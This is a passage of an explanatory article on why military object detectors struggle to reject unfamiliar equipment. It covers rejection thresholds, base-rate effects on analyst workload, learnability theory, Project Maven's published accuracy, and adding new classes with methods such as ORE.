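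Detectors normally drop boxes that score below the threshold, so a rejected robot would disappear from the screen. To make rejection useful, developers have to keep the box and give it a label such as "unknown". On a display like the Maven Smart System's, the box could have its own colour and perhaps show the nearest known class and the object's size. Naming the nearest class gives the analyst a starting point, but someone could easily shorten "unknown, nearest class: tank" to "tank" in a report.

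Bendale and Boult leave the next step to the system's designer, but suggest several options. A person could label the object so that developers can add a class for it later. The software could also call on another sensor, or clean up the image and try again. In one of their examples, OpenMax rejected a doctored photograph of a hammerhead shark, but accepted it as a hammerhead after a slight blur. *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) proposes giving each target an identifiability score to guide the decision. The score could help an analyst choose which boxes to check first.

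The share of "unknown" answers that are correct depends on how common unknown objects are. Suppose a classifier rejects 95 percent of unknown vehicles and wrongly rejects 5 percent of known ones, roughly the level of the best results above. If 2,000 vehicles pass along a road and 20 of them are unknown, the analyst has to check 118 "unknown" boxes, of which 19 are correct and 99 are false. About 16 percent of the "unknown" answers would be correct, compared with about 84 percent in Gao and colleagues' test, where a fifth of the classes were unknown.

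Developers could loosen the threshold to reduce false boxes, but the classifier would then assign more of the 20 unknown vehicles to known classes. If they leave the threshold as it is, about five in six "unknown" boxes will contain an ordinary vehicle, and a busy analyst may soon start dismissing them without checking them properly.

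## Why unknown objects still pass as known

Rejection methods work best on far unknowns, objects that look nothing like any known class. New military equipment is often a near unknown, an object that resembles a known class, such as a new launcher mounted on an existing truck chassis. A classifier can accept it as a known vehicle with high confidence. Better networks have only partly solved this problem, and theorists have shown that no method can solve it in every case.

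### Confident names for unfamiliar aircraft

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, measured how often this happens with aircraft. They used FGVC-Aircraft, a public collection of ordinary photographs, and treated 50 variants as known and 50 as unknown. An encoder network turned each photograph into features. A simple classifier trained on the known variants then named the aircraft, and a rejection test accepted or rejected the name.

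Their main measure is the high-confidence false known acceptance rate (HC-FKAR):

HC-FKAR = accepted unknown images with confidence of at least 0.9 / all unknown images with confidence of at least 0.9

If 400 images of unknown aircraft get a confidence of 0.9 or more and the system accepts 350 of them as known, the error rate for those images is 0.875. Chen and colleagues single out these high-confidence errors because many screening systems send only low-confidence cases to a person.

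They compared ResNet50, an older encoder, with DINOv2, a stronger one that learned from a much larger collection of images.

| Encoder | Rejection score | Known aircraft accepted and named correctly (%) | HC-FKAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Maximum softmax probability | 10.1 | 0.484 |
| DINOv2 | Maximum softmax probability | 49.5 | 0.869 |
| ResNet50 | Energy | 20.4 | 0.928 |
| DINOv2 | Energy | 66.7 | 0.982 |

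With the softmax score, the system using the stronger encoder, DINOv2, correctly identified almost five times as many known aircraft, but the rate of confident false acceptance rose from 0.484 to 0.869. Its threshold was not lenient, since it rejected 47.5 percent of the known aircraft.

Better features didn't help because they also make an unknown aircraft look more like its closest known relative. A stronger encoder detects more of what the aircraft in a class have in common, such as wing shape and engine position, and an unknown variant from the same family shares most of those features. In an invented example, a weaker encoder leads to raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three known classes, and softmax gives the first a confidence of 0.67. The correct class isn't among the three, so the extra features that a stronger encoder detects count toward the first class, the closest match, and raise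 its score to 6 and its confidence to 0.99.

However, the jump to 0.869 may overstate the change. Each encoder gives a different set of unknown images a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a higher rate doesn't prove that the system accepted more unknown aircraft overall. With DINOv2 and the softmax score, it accepted 31 percent of all the unknown aircraft. The rate also depends on the threshold, because any softmax threshold of 0.9 or lower would accept all of these high-confidence images and give a rate of 1 with any encoder.

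### What a stricter rule costs

Chen and colleagues' own method, EGUR-A, checks whether the image fits the class the classifier picked. The image has to lie close to that class's training images, and closer to them than to any other class's. Its nearest neighbours should mostly belong to the class, and its features should be clearly nearer to the class's average than to that of the next closest class. EGUR-A uses only the weakest of these results, so a good result on one check can't make up for a failure on another. It combines that result with a measure of how far the image's features depart from the general pattern of all known images.

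EGUR-A reduced the HC-FKAR to 0.071, but it rejected as "unknown" 69.8 percent of the aircraft the detector had been trained to recognise. It accepted and correctly named only 27 percent of the known aircraft.

Much of the improvement came from this strictness. Chen and colleagues also adjusted the thresholds of other methods until each rejected 69.8 percent of the known aircraft:

| Method | Confident unknown images accepted (%) | All unknown images accepted (%) | Known aircraft named correctly (%) |
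|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 46.6 | 18.5 | 28.2 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.6 | 11.6 | 29.5 |
| ViM | 9.7 | 7.8 | 27.4 |
| EGUR-A | 7.1 | 8.8 | 27.0 |

A higher threshold alone cut the softmax score's rate from 86.9 to 32.6 percent. ViM, an earlier method that also measures departure from the general pattern, came within 3 points of EGUR-A and accepted slightly fewer unknown aircraft overall. The checks on individual classes therefore seem to help only a little with confident errors on this dataset.

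On other photographs, EGUR-A rejected fewer known objects but accepted more unknown ones. It accepted 19.8 percent of the unknown birds that the classifier had labeled confidently, and rejected 41.1 percent of the known birds. On a set of 500 everyday classes, it accepted 33.6 percent of such unknowns and rejected 23.8 percent of the known objects. But when Chen and colleagues tested the bird and aircraft versions on photographs of textures, which are far unknowns, both versions rejected all of them.

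### A different question from the one asked

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that adjusting scores and thresholds can't fix this problem. The user wants to know whether an object comes from outside the known classes. Softmax and similar scores measure only how uncertain the classifier is between known classes, and distance scores measure only how far the image's features are from those of the training images. These scores often separate known objects from unknown ones, but an unknown object can still be classified with confidence or have features close to those of the training images.

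Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had learned to tell cats from vehicles, which doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs. The dogs' features therefore overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a distance score separated known images from dogs with an AUROC of 53.7 percent, barely better than guessing. A classifier trained on tanks and trucks might likewise learn to tell them apart by the tanks' tracks, without learning what distinguishes a tank from a tracked robot.

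High uncertainty can also wrongly suggest that an image contains an unknown object. A photograph of a tank on a transporter truck shows two known classes, and a classifier may be uncertain which one to choose. Li and colleagues found this pattern in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. When known images contained objects from several classes, uncertainty scores separated them from unknown images with an AUROC of only about 60 percent.

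Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features themselves by training a simple classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, which a real developer couldn't do. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, this classifier fell more than 5 points short of perfect separation on a difficult set of near unknowns. They call this error irreducible, which slightly overstates the result, because their classifier could draw only flat boundaries and a more flexible one might do better.

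The ordinary rejection methods did even worse, partly because they gave weight to features that didn't help. Selecting the most useful features raised the AUROC of one distance score by more than 10 points on average, but selecting them required examples of the unknown images. Features selected for one set of unknowns also made the score worse at detecting others. A developer who tuned a detector to reject farm machinery could therefore make it less likely to reject an unfamiliar launcher.

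Li and colleagues also tested several common remedies:

- **An extra "unknown" class.** They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters or mice, which resembled the known classes more.
- **Training for uncertainty on unknown examples.** This improved the detection of most new classes in their tests. It also cut accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance by more than 10 percent.
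- **Measuring the model's uncertainty about itself.** A developer can train several networks and treat their disagreement as a warning. With more known training data, the networks agree more, including on unknown objects, so the warning gets weaker.

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that a score can be useful even if it doesn't directly measure whether an object is unknown, just as a smoke detector is useful even though it measures particles in the air rather than fire. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that extensive pre-training on many classes generally improves them. Their argument is strongest for near unknowns, because the scores are most likely to be wrong when an unknown object shares the features that define a known class.

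### When unfamiliar images look more likely

One could instead train a model to estimate how likely any image is, and reject the unlikely ones. Generative models, which learn to produce images like their training data, can provide this estimate. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses, and then tested them on photographs of house numbers.

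The models assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the photographs they had trained on, so a rule that rejected unlikely images would have rejected photographs of dogs and accepted house numbers. For one model, Glow, the average was 3.46 bits per pixel value on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 on house numbers, where a lower number means a more likely image. Each image has 3,072 such values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

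Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with other pairs of image sets, but it didn't always hold when the training and test sets were swapped. A Glow model trained on house numbers didn't assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. For a restricted type of model, they could explain the effect by the average and spread of the pixel values and the shape of the model's likelihood estimate. They advise against using these estimates to detect unfamiliar inputs until researchers understand the behaviour better.

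An image can be likely by this measure and still be unlike anything in the training data. Suppose each of the 3,072 pixel values varies independently around a medium grey, following a normal distribution. The image with the highest density is plain grey, because every pixel has its most likely value. But random variation makes every training image speckled, and a plain grey one would practically never occur. Similarly, a model might rate an unknown vehicle on smooth sand as more likely than a known truck in a cluttered street, though this is a guess because the study included no overhead images.

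Li and colleagues add that even a perfect estimate of how likely a known object is to produce an image wouldn't be enough. The right decision depends on comparing that with how likely an unknown object is to produce the image, which the model doesn't estimate. In one of their tests, they deliberately made a model of the known images' features less accurate, and its detection of unknown images improved steadily.

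### What theory rules out

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when out-of-distribution detection is possible. They call it learnable if some training procedure that uses only examples of known objects gets ever closer to the best available rule as the number of examples grows. The same procedure must work for every combination of known and unknown objects in a specified range.

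They prove that the task isn't learnable if that range includes every possible combination. The main obstacle is that a known and an unknown object can produce the same image. Suppose that 10 percent of known tanks and 10 percent of unknown ones sit under netting and look identical. A rule can accept those images as known and miss a tenth of the unknown tanks, or reject them and lose a tenth of the known ones. Accepting makes fewer errors overall if unknown tanks are rare, but more if they are in the majority. The training data contain no unknown tanks, so they can't show how common those tanks are.

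The task can remain unlearnable even without overlap. For example, known trucks might be 7.0, 7.2 and 7.4 metres long and unknown ones 7.1 and 7.3 metres, with the alternation continuing at ever finer spacing. No length belongs to both groups, but any finite set of training examples leaves gaps that could contain either kind. Fang and colleagues prove a result of this sort for classifiers of limited complexity, which include typical neural networks.

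Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also prove that a lack of overlap isn't enough, even for procedures that may collect as many examples as they need. But they show that the task becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates known from unknown objects. If every unknown truck differs in length from every known one by more than half a metre, a rule that accepts only lengths within half a metre of a training example will never accept an unknown truck. It will also wrongly reject known trucks less often as the training examples fill in the range of known lengths. The task is also learnable if the groups don't overlap and the probability of either kind changes smoothly from one image to the next.

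Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for far unknowns, which are images whose classes and styles are clearly different. Both sets of proofs cover the worst case within a range of possibilities. A developer who expects a few particular kinds of vehicle faces an easier task. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that rejection methods may succeed on benchmarks because real images have favourable properties.

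These replies help less with detecting near unknowns, the objects most likely to violate the minimum distance. A developer can't check that distance without examples of the unknown objects. Covering the known classes thoroughly also takes far more examples as the number of features grows. If 10 examples cover the range of one feature, covering every combination of six features at the same spacing takes a million. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

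### What counts as an object

The theory assumes someone has already picked out the thing to be judged, but a detector must find it first. The instruction "detect every unknown object" doesn't specify what to look for. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, call the task ill-posed for this reason. They ask whether a car's tyres are objects. The wheels, mirrors and headlights could each count as objects too, depending on the application. On a military road, the same question arises for a truck's antenna, the crates on its bed and the tarpaulin covering them.

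This difficulty arises when a detector has to search for objects that nobody has listed. An image classifier avoids it because someone has already chosen the image, and the classifier only decides whether it fits a known class. A detector for ordinary classes also avoids it because its label set defines what to report.

Without a definition of "unknown object", testers can't count how many a detector missed. Hosoya and colleagues note that researchers often use absolute open-set error and Wilderness Impact, which count unknown objects labeled as known classes but ignore known objects labeled "unknown". A detector could therefore improve on both measures by labeling nearly everything "unknown". Detectors' rankings on these measures also changed with the confidence threshold, so researchers could change which detector ranked first by choosing a different threshold.

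Hosoya and colleagues propose a narrower task, in which the known and unknown classes all belong to a broader class chosen in advance. For example, a detector trained on some animal species would report unfamiliar animals as "unknown" and ignore unfamiliar furniture. A military detector for unlisted vehicles would have to report the tracked robot but could ignore a tyre or a crate, and testers could count its misses. Users can include several broader classes, but someone has to name each one, and a detector limited to vehicles would not have to report a radar mast.

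The narrower task was also hard. Hosoya and colleagues tested three detectors designed for unknown objects on civilian photographs of animals, vehicles, birds and traffic signs. None did well enough for practical use. They were often no better at finding unknown objects than a standard detector with a simple uncertainty measure added, and sometimes they were worse. This was despite two of them having used examples of the unknown classes during development.

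Hosoya and colleagues expected unknown objects to be easier to detect when they resemble known ones. That is probably true of drawing a box around the object, since an unfamiliar truck still has wheels and a cab. But Chen and colleagues' results on aircraft show that the same resemblance makes the object harder to reject as unknown once the detector has found it. The narrower task removes the confusion over tyres and crates, so most of the remaining unknown objects are ones that resemble known objects.

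### Ten unknown objects in 10,000 detections

In the earlier example, where one vehicle in 100 was unknown, false flags already outnumbered correct ones. The imbalance gets much worse when unknown objects are rarer. Suppose a detector draws 10,000 boxes in a day and only 10 contain unknown objects. A rejection rule that catches 80 percent of unknown objects and wrongly rejects 5 percent of known ones would flag 8 of the 10 unknown objects and about 500 of the 9,990 known ones. Of the roughly 508 flags the analyst gets, about 1.6 percent would be correct.

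The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = ur / [ur + (1 − u)f]

Here u is the share of detections that contain unknown objects, r is the share of unknown objects that the rule catches, and f is the share of known objects that it wrongly rejects. Known objects are so common in this example that f matters much more than r. Catching all 10 unknown objects would raise the share of correct flags to only 2 percent.

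The table shows other possibilities for the same 10,000 detections. The last row uses the rates that EGUR-A achieved on aircraft.

| Known objects wrongly rejected (%) | Unknown objects caught (%) | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 10 | 8 | 44 |
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 80 | 500 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 69.8 | 91.2 | 6,973 | 9 | 0.1 |

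Catching 80 percent of unknown objects while falsely flagging only 5 percent of known ones is optimistic when the unknowns are difficult. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of known images. On average, more than 60 percent of the unknown images still passed as known under scores based on the classifier's output. At that rate, the rule in the example would catch fewer than 4 of the 10 unknown objects and still falsely flag about 500 known ones.

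This problem does not show up in many published results because they use AUROC, which compares known and unknown objects in pairs. Its value is the same whether unknown objects make up half the detections or one in 1,000. When unknown objects are rare, a classifier with a high AUROC can therefore still be wrong about most of the objects it flags as unknown.

The 508 flags might still be useful. If an analyst needs 10 seconds for each, checking them all takes about 85 minutes, compared with almost 28 hours for all 10,000 boxes. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding eight new weapons, but probably not eight wheelbarrows. In video, the software could also reduce the number of checks by combining flags on the same vehicle across many frames. But two of the unknown objects would keep known labels on the screen, and nothing would prompt the analyst to look at them again.

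Another way to reduce the work is to put the riskiest decisions first. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) separately estimates the risk of accepting an unknown object, assigning a known object to the wrong class, and rejecting a known object. The calculation includes an explicit assumption about how common unknown objects are. Suppose an image is 100 times as likely to appear when the object is unknown as when it is known. The chance that the object is unknown is then 99 percent if half of all objects are unknown, but only 9 percent if one in 1,000 is. A unit in the field would have to guess the share of unknown objects, and could easily be wrong by a factor of 10.

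### Snow, dust and new sensors

The 5 percent figure holds only while known objects look much as they did when the developers set the threshold. Tamang and colleagues list lighting, image resolution and background among the things that can change after training. A different camera can change all three at once, even if no new classes appear.

Suppose dust obscures half of the 10,000 detections and raises the rate of wrong rejections among them to 30 percent. False flags then increase from about 500 to 1,750. Even if the rule still catches 8 unknown objects, fewer than one flag in 200 is now correct. The extra flags would also cluster on the days when the images are hardest for an analyst to check.

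In these false rejections, the software may assign a known object a probability of almost 1 of being unknown. Erlygin and colleagues explain that this happens because a corrupted image can end up far from every known class. Their method adds a penalty for rejected images whose features are too vague to point to any particular unknown object. On image and audio benchmarks, it was the best or tied for the best at ranking decisions by their risk of error. The method marks doubtful rejections for review but doesn't restore detail lost to dust.

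Developers can also make the classifier less sensitive to weather by training it on more varied images. Li and colleagues point out a conflict here, because developers design networks to give the same answer despite such changes and then use those answers to detect change. For a military user, it would often be more useful to keep recognising the dusty truck than to flag it. The software could report poor image quality separately, so that an analyst could distinguish "the picture is bad" from "the vehicle is new". (How fielded systems perform in bad conditions is a separate question.)

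### What small benchmarks leave out

The usual open-set test on MSTAR's radar images has more unknown vehicle types than known ones, so a method can score well even if it rejects known vehicles often enough to overwhelm an analyst in the field. The best method misnamed or rejected about 6 percent of the known vehicles. If nearly all of these errors were rejections, the method would wrongly flag over 500 known vehicles as unknown in 10,000 detections.

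When unknown objects are rare, a classifier must wrongly reject very few known vehicles, and a small test also can't confirm a rate that low. By a standard statistical rule, a tester needs about 3,000 independent images of known vehicles, with none wrongly rejected, to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 percent. Pictures of the same vehicle from slightly different angles don't count as independent, because the classifier tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong.

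A test with seven unknown types also measures only how a method handles those seven. Because the viewing angle barely changes in MSTAR, the standard test can't measure how many known vehicles a method would reject as unknown from a much steeper angle. MSTAR is still useful for comparing methods, and a method that fails on it is unlikely to do better in the field.

Larger civilian benchmarks have a related weakness. Hosoya and colleagues note that in the standard test for detectors, the 20 known classes have little relation to the 60 unknown ones. Many of the unknown objects, such as food and kitchen items, are therefore far unknowns for a detector trained on vehicles, animals and people. An army's next armoured vehicle will probably resemble its last one more closely than these objects resemble the known classes.

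A more realistic test would use weeks of unselected footage in varied weather and count every flag. People would also have to look for unknown objects among the boxes the rule accepted. In the example above, only 2 of the roughly 9,490 accepted boxes contain an unknown object, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

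## New and altered equipment, and how classes are added

Suppose a detector with the classes tank, truck and person gets three objects wrong: a tracked supply robot, which no annotator has ever labelled; a tank covered in welded sheet metal; and an inflatable tank. The three errors have different causes, though a news story might say each time that new equipment had fooled the AI. Rejecting unknown objects would not fix all of them.

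### A new type, a changed appearance or a decoy

| What the camera films | Is it a known class? | Correct answer | Could open-set recognition catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply robot (new type of object) | No | "Unknown" | Yes, in principle |
| Tank under sheet metal (changed appearance) | Yes | "Tank" | No, because "unknown" would be an error |
| Inflatable tank (decoy) | No | "Unknown", or "decoy" if that is a class | Only if the image differs from one of a real tank |

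The classifier needs a new class for the robot, or at least a way to reject it, but for the tank under sheet metal it needs more training images with the old label. An analyst might still prefer a box marked "unknown" to no box.

An inflatable tank counts as an unknown object because it isn't a tank. Its makers deliberately copy the features that people and detectors use to recognise tanks, which makes it a near unknown. If the decoy and a real tank produce identical images, no rule that uses only the image can separate them. A second sensor might, for example by detecting heat from a real tank's engine. Developers who have pictures of decoys can add a "decoy" class, but it may not cover later designs.

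A detector's output also depends on how its classes are defined. A tank whose turret has blown off is still a tank to someone counting losses, but not to someone choosing targets. If the annotators labelled wrecks as tanks, the detector will keep flagging vehicles for analysts that can no longer fight. If they left wrecks out, a wreck is a near unknown, meaning an object that resembles a known class but doesn't belong to any.

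### The Marines, the missiles and the tanks in Ukraine

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers trained a detector on Marines walking around, then challenged the Marines to reach it undetected. The detector missed two who somersaulted toward it and two who crept up under a cardboard box.

A somersaulting Marine is a clear case of changed appearance, because the detector had a class for people. The cardboard box is harder to categorize as a case, because mostly cardboard was visible to the camera and "not a person" was a fair description of it. A detector that marked a moving box as "unknown" would have given someone a reason to look. The story shows that a detector can miss people who move in unfamiliar ways, but it can't provide an error rate because it is a secondhand account of a few people and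 one experimental detector.

In 2021, Defense One reported an Air Force general's account of an experimental classifier that was right about 25 percent of the time while its confidence was 90 percent. The classifier had learned to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle, and the testers then gave it images of several missiles seen from almost directly overhead. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would probably have let most of the wrong labels through.

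This was again a known class with a changed appearance, and the result agrees with the radar tests in which accuracy fell as the viewing angle moved away from the training angle. The general's remarks didn't include the number of test images, so the 25 percent figure is more an illustration than a measurement.

The war in Ukraine has produced many examples of altered equipment. Russian crews have welded cages and metal shells onto tanks to protect them from drones, and Russian assault troops have ridden motorcycles. There seems to be no public measurement of how either affected a detector. A shell probably has some effect because it changes a tank's outline. A motorcycle is an ordinary object, so a detector with the class "bike" may label it correctly. Using motorcycles in assaults was a change in tactics.

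The closest evidence from a fielded system comes from Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, reports that Maven's algorithms had trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The review gives no figures for the damaged tanks.

### Maven's published accuracy

The most widely repeated figures for Maven date from 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *NYT*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, cites Bloomberg's finding that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. Maven's figure fell to 30 percent in snow. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* repeats the 84 and 60 percent figures but applies them to objects in general, so it is unclear whether the test covered only tanks.

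The software's accuracy rose to 80 percent during the first combat trials. It was about 60 percent after a few days, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017).

| Period | Setting | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | Video from a ScanEagle drone | 60 percent correct after a few days, about 80 percent after just over a week |
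| Not stated | Afghanistan | 70 percent success |
| Not stated | Philippines, with the models that had reached 70 percent in Afghanistan | 30 percent success |
| Published in 2024 | Tanks, in various kinds of imagery | About 60 percent correct, 30 percent in snow |
| Long after Maven's arrival in Ukraine | Ukraine | 10 incorrect detections per square kilometre |

*Point, click, destroy* takes the figures for Afghanistan and the Philippines from Manson's book. People in the Philippines walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The class "person" was the same in both countries, so the drop of 40 points is another effect of changed appearance. The same is true of tanks in snow. Better rejection could at most have turned some of these errors into "unknown".

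The book also gives a rate of 10 incorrect detections per square kilometre, a different measure that counts errors by area. At that rate, an area 10 kilometres long and 10 wide would produce 1,000 false boxes, and an analyst who needed 10 seconds for each would spend almost three hours on them. The share of boxes that are wrong also depends on how many are correct. If each square kilometre also contained 2 correctly labelled vehicles, 10 of the 12 boxes would be wrong, but if it contained 40, 10 of the 50 would be wrong.

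It also doesn't show what the false boxes contained. Some of Maven's early errors didn't involve unfamiliar equipment. In Somalia in 2017, the algorithms labelled clouds as school buses, and in Afghanistan a year later they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings.

All these figures are out of date because the Pentagon has kept retraining Maven's models, but no newer public accuracy figure has been found. The old figures are useful mainly for showing how much accuracy can change from one setting to another.

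### From an odd sighting to a new class

Someone has to notice the supply robot before it can be added to a label set. If the detector ignores it, the first report will have to come from raw video or another source, such as a captured robot. Someone then has to decide whether to give the robot its own class. Widening the class "truck" to include it would take less work, but analysts would no longer be able to search for supply robots separately from trucks.

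Developers then need accurately labelled images, and training a single algorithm might take 10,000 of them, according to *Point, click, destroy*. One algorithm can cover several classes, so this isn't the number needed for each new class. A unit that collected 50 usable images a day would need 200 days to reach 10,000.

The pictures may have been taken but not kept. When Maven's staff tried to build an algorithm to hunt submarines, they found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were erased after every mission. The Navy resisted at first but eventually provided data. The team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from sources such as infrared systems and cameras on boats and in ports.

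Before a war, a military can start collecting images of equipment that a rival already operates. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Manson, describes a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train Maven's algorithms on them. Collecting images in advance doesn't work for a vehicle that the rival has kept hidden, and the first pictures of it may be a few blurred frames from the front line.

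Annotators have to box the tanks and trucks in the new images as well as the robots, because training would otherwise treat the tanks and trucks as background. They also have to recheck the old training images, in case some contain robots that nobody labelled at the time.

After retraining, testers have to check the old classes as well as the new one. Because the robot has tracks, a detector that has learned "supply robot" may start giving that label to some tanks, and a test on robots alone would miss the error. How much testing is enough is partly a policy question. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, Manson reports that Colonel Cukor pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in live wars. He argued that the only way to improve AI was to put it on the battlefield before it was reliable.

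The argument has some merit, since no test range has every kind of snow, wreck and background. But the detector's errors harm the people who rely on it and the people it mislabels. Field use also produces few corrections for objects the detector ignores.

Finally, the new model has to reach its users. On a server this can be a software update, but installing it on a drone is harder. Hendrix reports big problems getting the algorithms for Chinese vessels onto commercial companies' drones. Some companies didn't think they needed them because they had their own algorithms. Another obstacle was ocean spray on a boat's lens, which could make an algorithm lose track of a ship it had already found.

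Users also have to accept the model. During the Somalia trials, the software assessed each video frame separately, so its boxes flickered on and off. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. They tried it again only after someone familiar with their work came to help adjust how it displayed detections.

### How long an update takes

The shortest published times cover only part of this process. In the 2017 trials, the rise to about 80 percent took just over a week and, according to Government Executive, a few software updates. Those updates improved results on people, cars and buildings, and its report mentions no new classes.

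When the war in Ukraine began in February 2022, Maven wasn't adapted to the country, snow or tanks, according to the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026, machine-made transcript). The US team gathered more satellite images, pressed Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business for better algorithms and had the algorithms retrained "overnight". The team used pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. It isn't clear from the interview whether "tank" was missing from the label set or the detectors had learned it from the wrong pictures.

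"Overnight" refers to the retraining. According to Kraus, Ukraine began receiving Maven's findings regularly in May, after the team had resolved some early technical difficulties, so the whole adjustment took up to three months. A column of tanks on an open road was also an unusually good source of examples, because it contained many vehicles of a familiar kind and everyone knew where to look.

Training time can be a poor guide to how long it takes to add a class. Suppose analysts need three weeks to realise that the supply robot is new, four weeks to collect pictures of it and one week to label them. Training takes one night, and testing and installation take two weeks. The robot then operates for about ten weeks before the detector can identify it, and cutting the training time to an hour would barely shorten that delay.

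Updates for drones seem to be slower. Manson told Bateman that the algorithms for drones are "never delivered on time", and blamed both bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting them to many different drones.

### ORE, a partly automated version

In 2021, Joseph and colleagues introduced a detector called ORE, short for Open World Object Detector, which automates some of these steps. It is a modified Faster R-CNN for everyday photographs. It works as follows:

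1. **Label possible unknowns during training.** Among the candidate boxes that don't overlap any labelled object, ORE takes those that the first stage scores highest and labels them "unknown", much as OSAD does. These are pseudo-labels, meaning labels that software assigns without a person checking them.
2. **Separate the classes.** For every class, including "unknown", ORE keeps a typical point in feature space, p_i. An object with features f then adds the following amount to the loss for each class:
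 D(f, p_i) if i is the object's own class, and max{0, Δ − D(f, p_i)} if it is not
 D is the distance, and Δ is the gap that ORE tries to keep between an object and the other classes. Suppose Δ is 10 and a truck lies 2 from the typical truck, 7 from the typical tank and 12 from the typical unknown object. The loss is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. Training can lower it by moving the truck's features toward other trucks or away from tanks.
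3. **Identify unknown objects by energy.** ORE calculates the energy score described earlier, which tends to be higher for unknown objects. It compares the score with two fitted Weibull curves, one for known objects and one for unknown ones. If the score fits the second curve better, the answer is "unknown".
4. **Ask a person.** Someone looks through the unknown objects, picks out the classes that matter and supplies labelled examples.
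5. **Learn the new classes.** ORE trains on the new examples, then on a small stored set that covers both old and new classes.

ORE therefore automates the noticing and makes the retraining cheaper. A person still has to name the robot and label pictures of it.

The pseudo-labels depend on the first stage, which normally learns to suppress unlabelled objects. A robot that already gets a low score won't be among the highest-scoring boxes, while a shed might be. Joseph and colleagues also fitted the two energy curves to a small set of images with both known and unknown objects, so ORE needs some labelled examples of the unknown before it can recognise any.

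In the main test, ORE first learned the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, while 60 other COCO classes remained unknown. A standard Faster R-CNN labelled unknown objects as known classes 13,396 times, and ORE did so 8,234 times. The Wilderness Impact fell from 7.0 to 2.2, with almost no change in the mAP on known classes. Despite this considerable improvement, ORE still made errors such as labelling a giraffe as a horse in one sample photograph.

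### Forgetting the old classes

A detector trained only on new classes can lose its ability to recognize the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because all the classes share most of the network's weights, and training changes those weights to fit the new examples.

Joseph and colleagues report results for a detector trained on 10 classes of PASCAL VOC and then on the other 10. After the second round, its average precision had fallen from 88.6 to 0.2 percent for cars and from 79.6 to 0 percent for buses. If a military unit added a "supply robot" class in this way, its detector could stop recognizing trucks.

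The usual remedy is replay, which means storing some old examples and training on them again. ORE stores at least 50 labelled objects per class. For the 38 classes in Maven's first list, that would be at least 1,900 objects. The table shows the results when Joseph and colleagues added 20 COCO classes to the first 20. The "oracle" detector has access to all the labels throughout.

| Method | mAP on the 20 old classes (%) | mAP on the 20 new classes (%) |
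|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, before adding classes | 56.2 | – |
| Faster R-CNN, trained on new classes only | 4.1 | 25.7 |
| Faster R-CNN with replay | 51.1 | 23.8 |
| ORE, which includes replay | 52.4 | 25.6 |
| Oracle | 55.0 | 30.3 |

Replay accounts for nearly all of the recovery, and the rest of ORE adds only slightly more than a point on the old classes. ORE's main advantage at this stage is that it less often gives a known label to objects from classes that are still unknown. It did so 7,772 times, compared with 12,497 for Faster R-CNN with replay.

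In ORE, storing just 10 objects per class raised the mean average precision on the old classes from 8.7 to 46.8 percent. Storing more than 50 barely helped. With 100 objects per class, the number of unknown objects given a known name rose from 7,772 to 11,065, an increase that a developer who checked only the known classes would have missed.

Adding a single class is closer to the supply robot's case. When ORE learned "television" after the other 19 PASCAL VOC classes, it scored 60.1 percent on televisions. A detector trained on all 20 classes from the start scored 70.3 percent, so adding the class late lowered the television score by about 10 points. ORE's average on the other 19 classes was 69.4 percent, compared with 70.9 percent for a detector trained on those 19 alone.

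That comparison favours retraining on everything whenever the old data are available, but Joseph and colleagues assume they aren't. An armed force with a labelled archive could keep its old images and accept a longer training run, but it also needs someone able to do the retraining. Kraus recounts that after Google left Project Maven, another company maintained its algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work.

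### New drones from their radio signals

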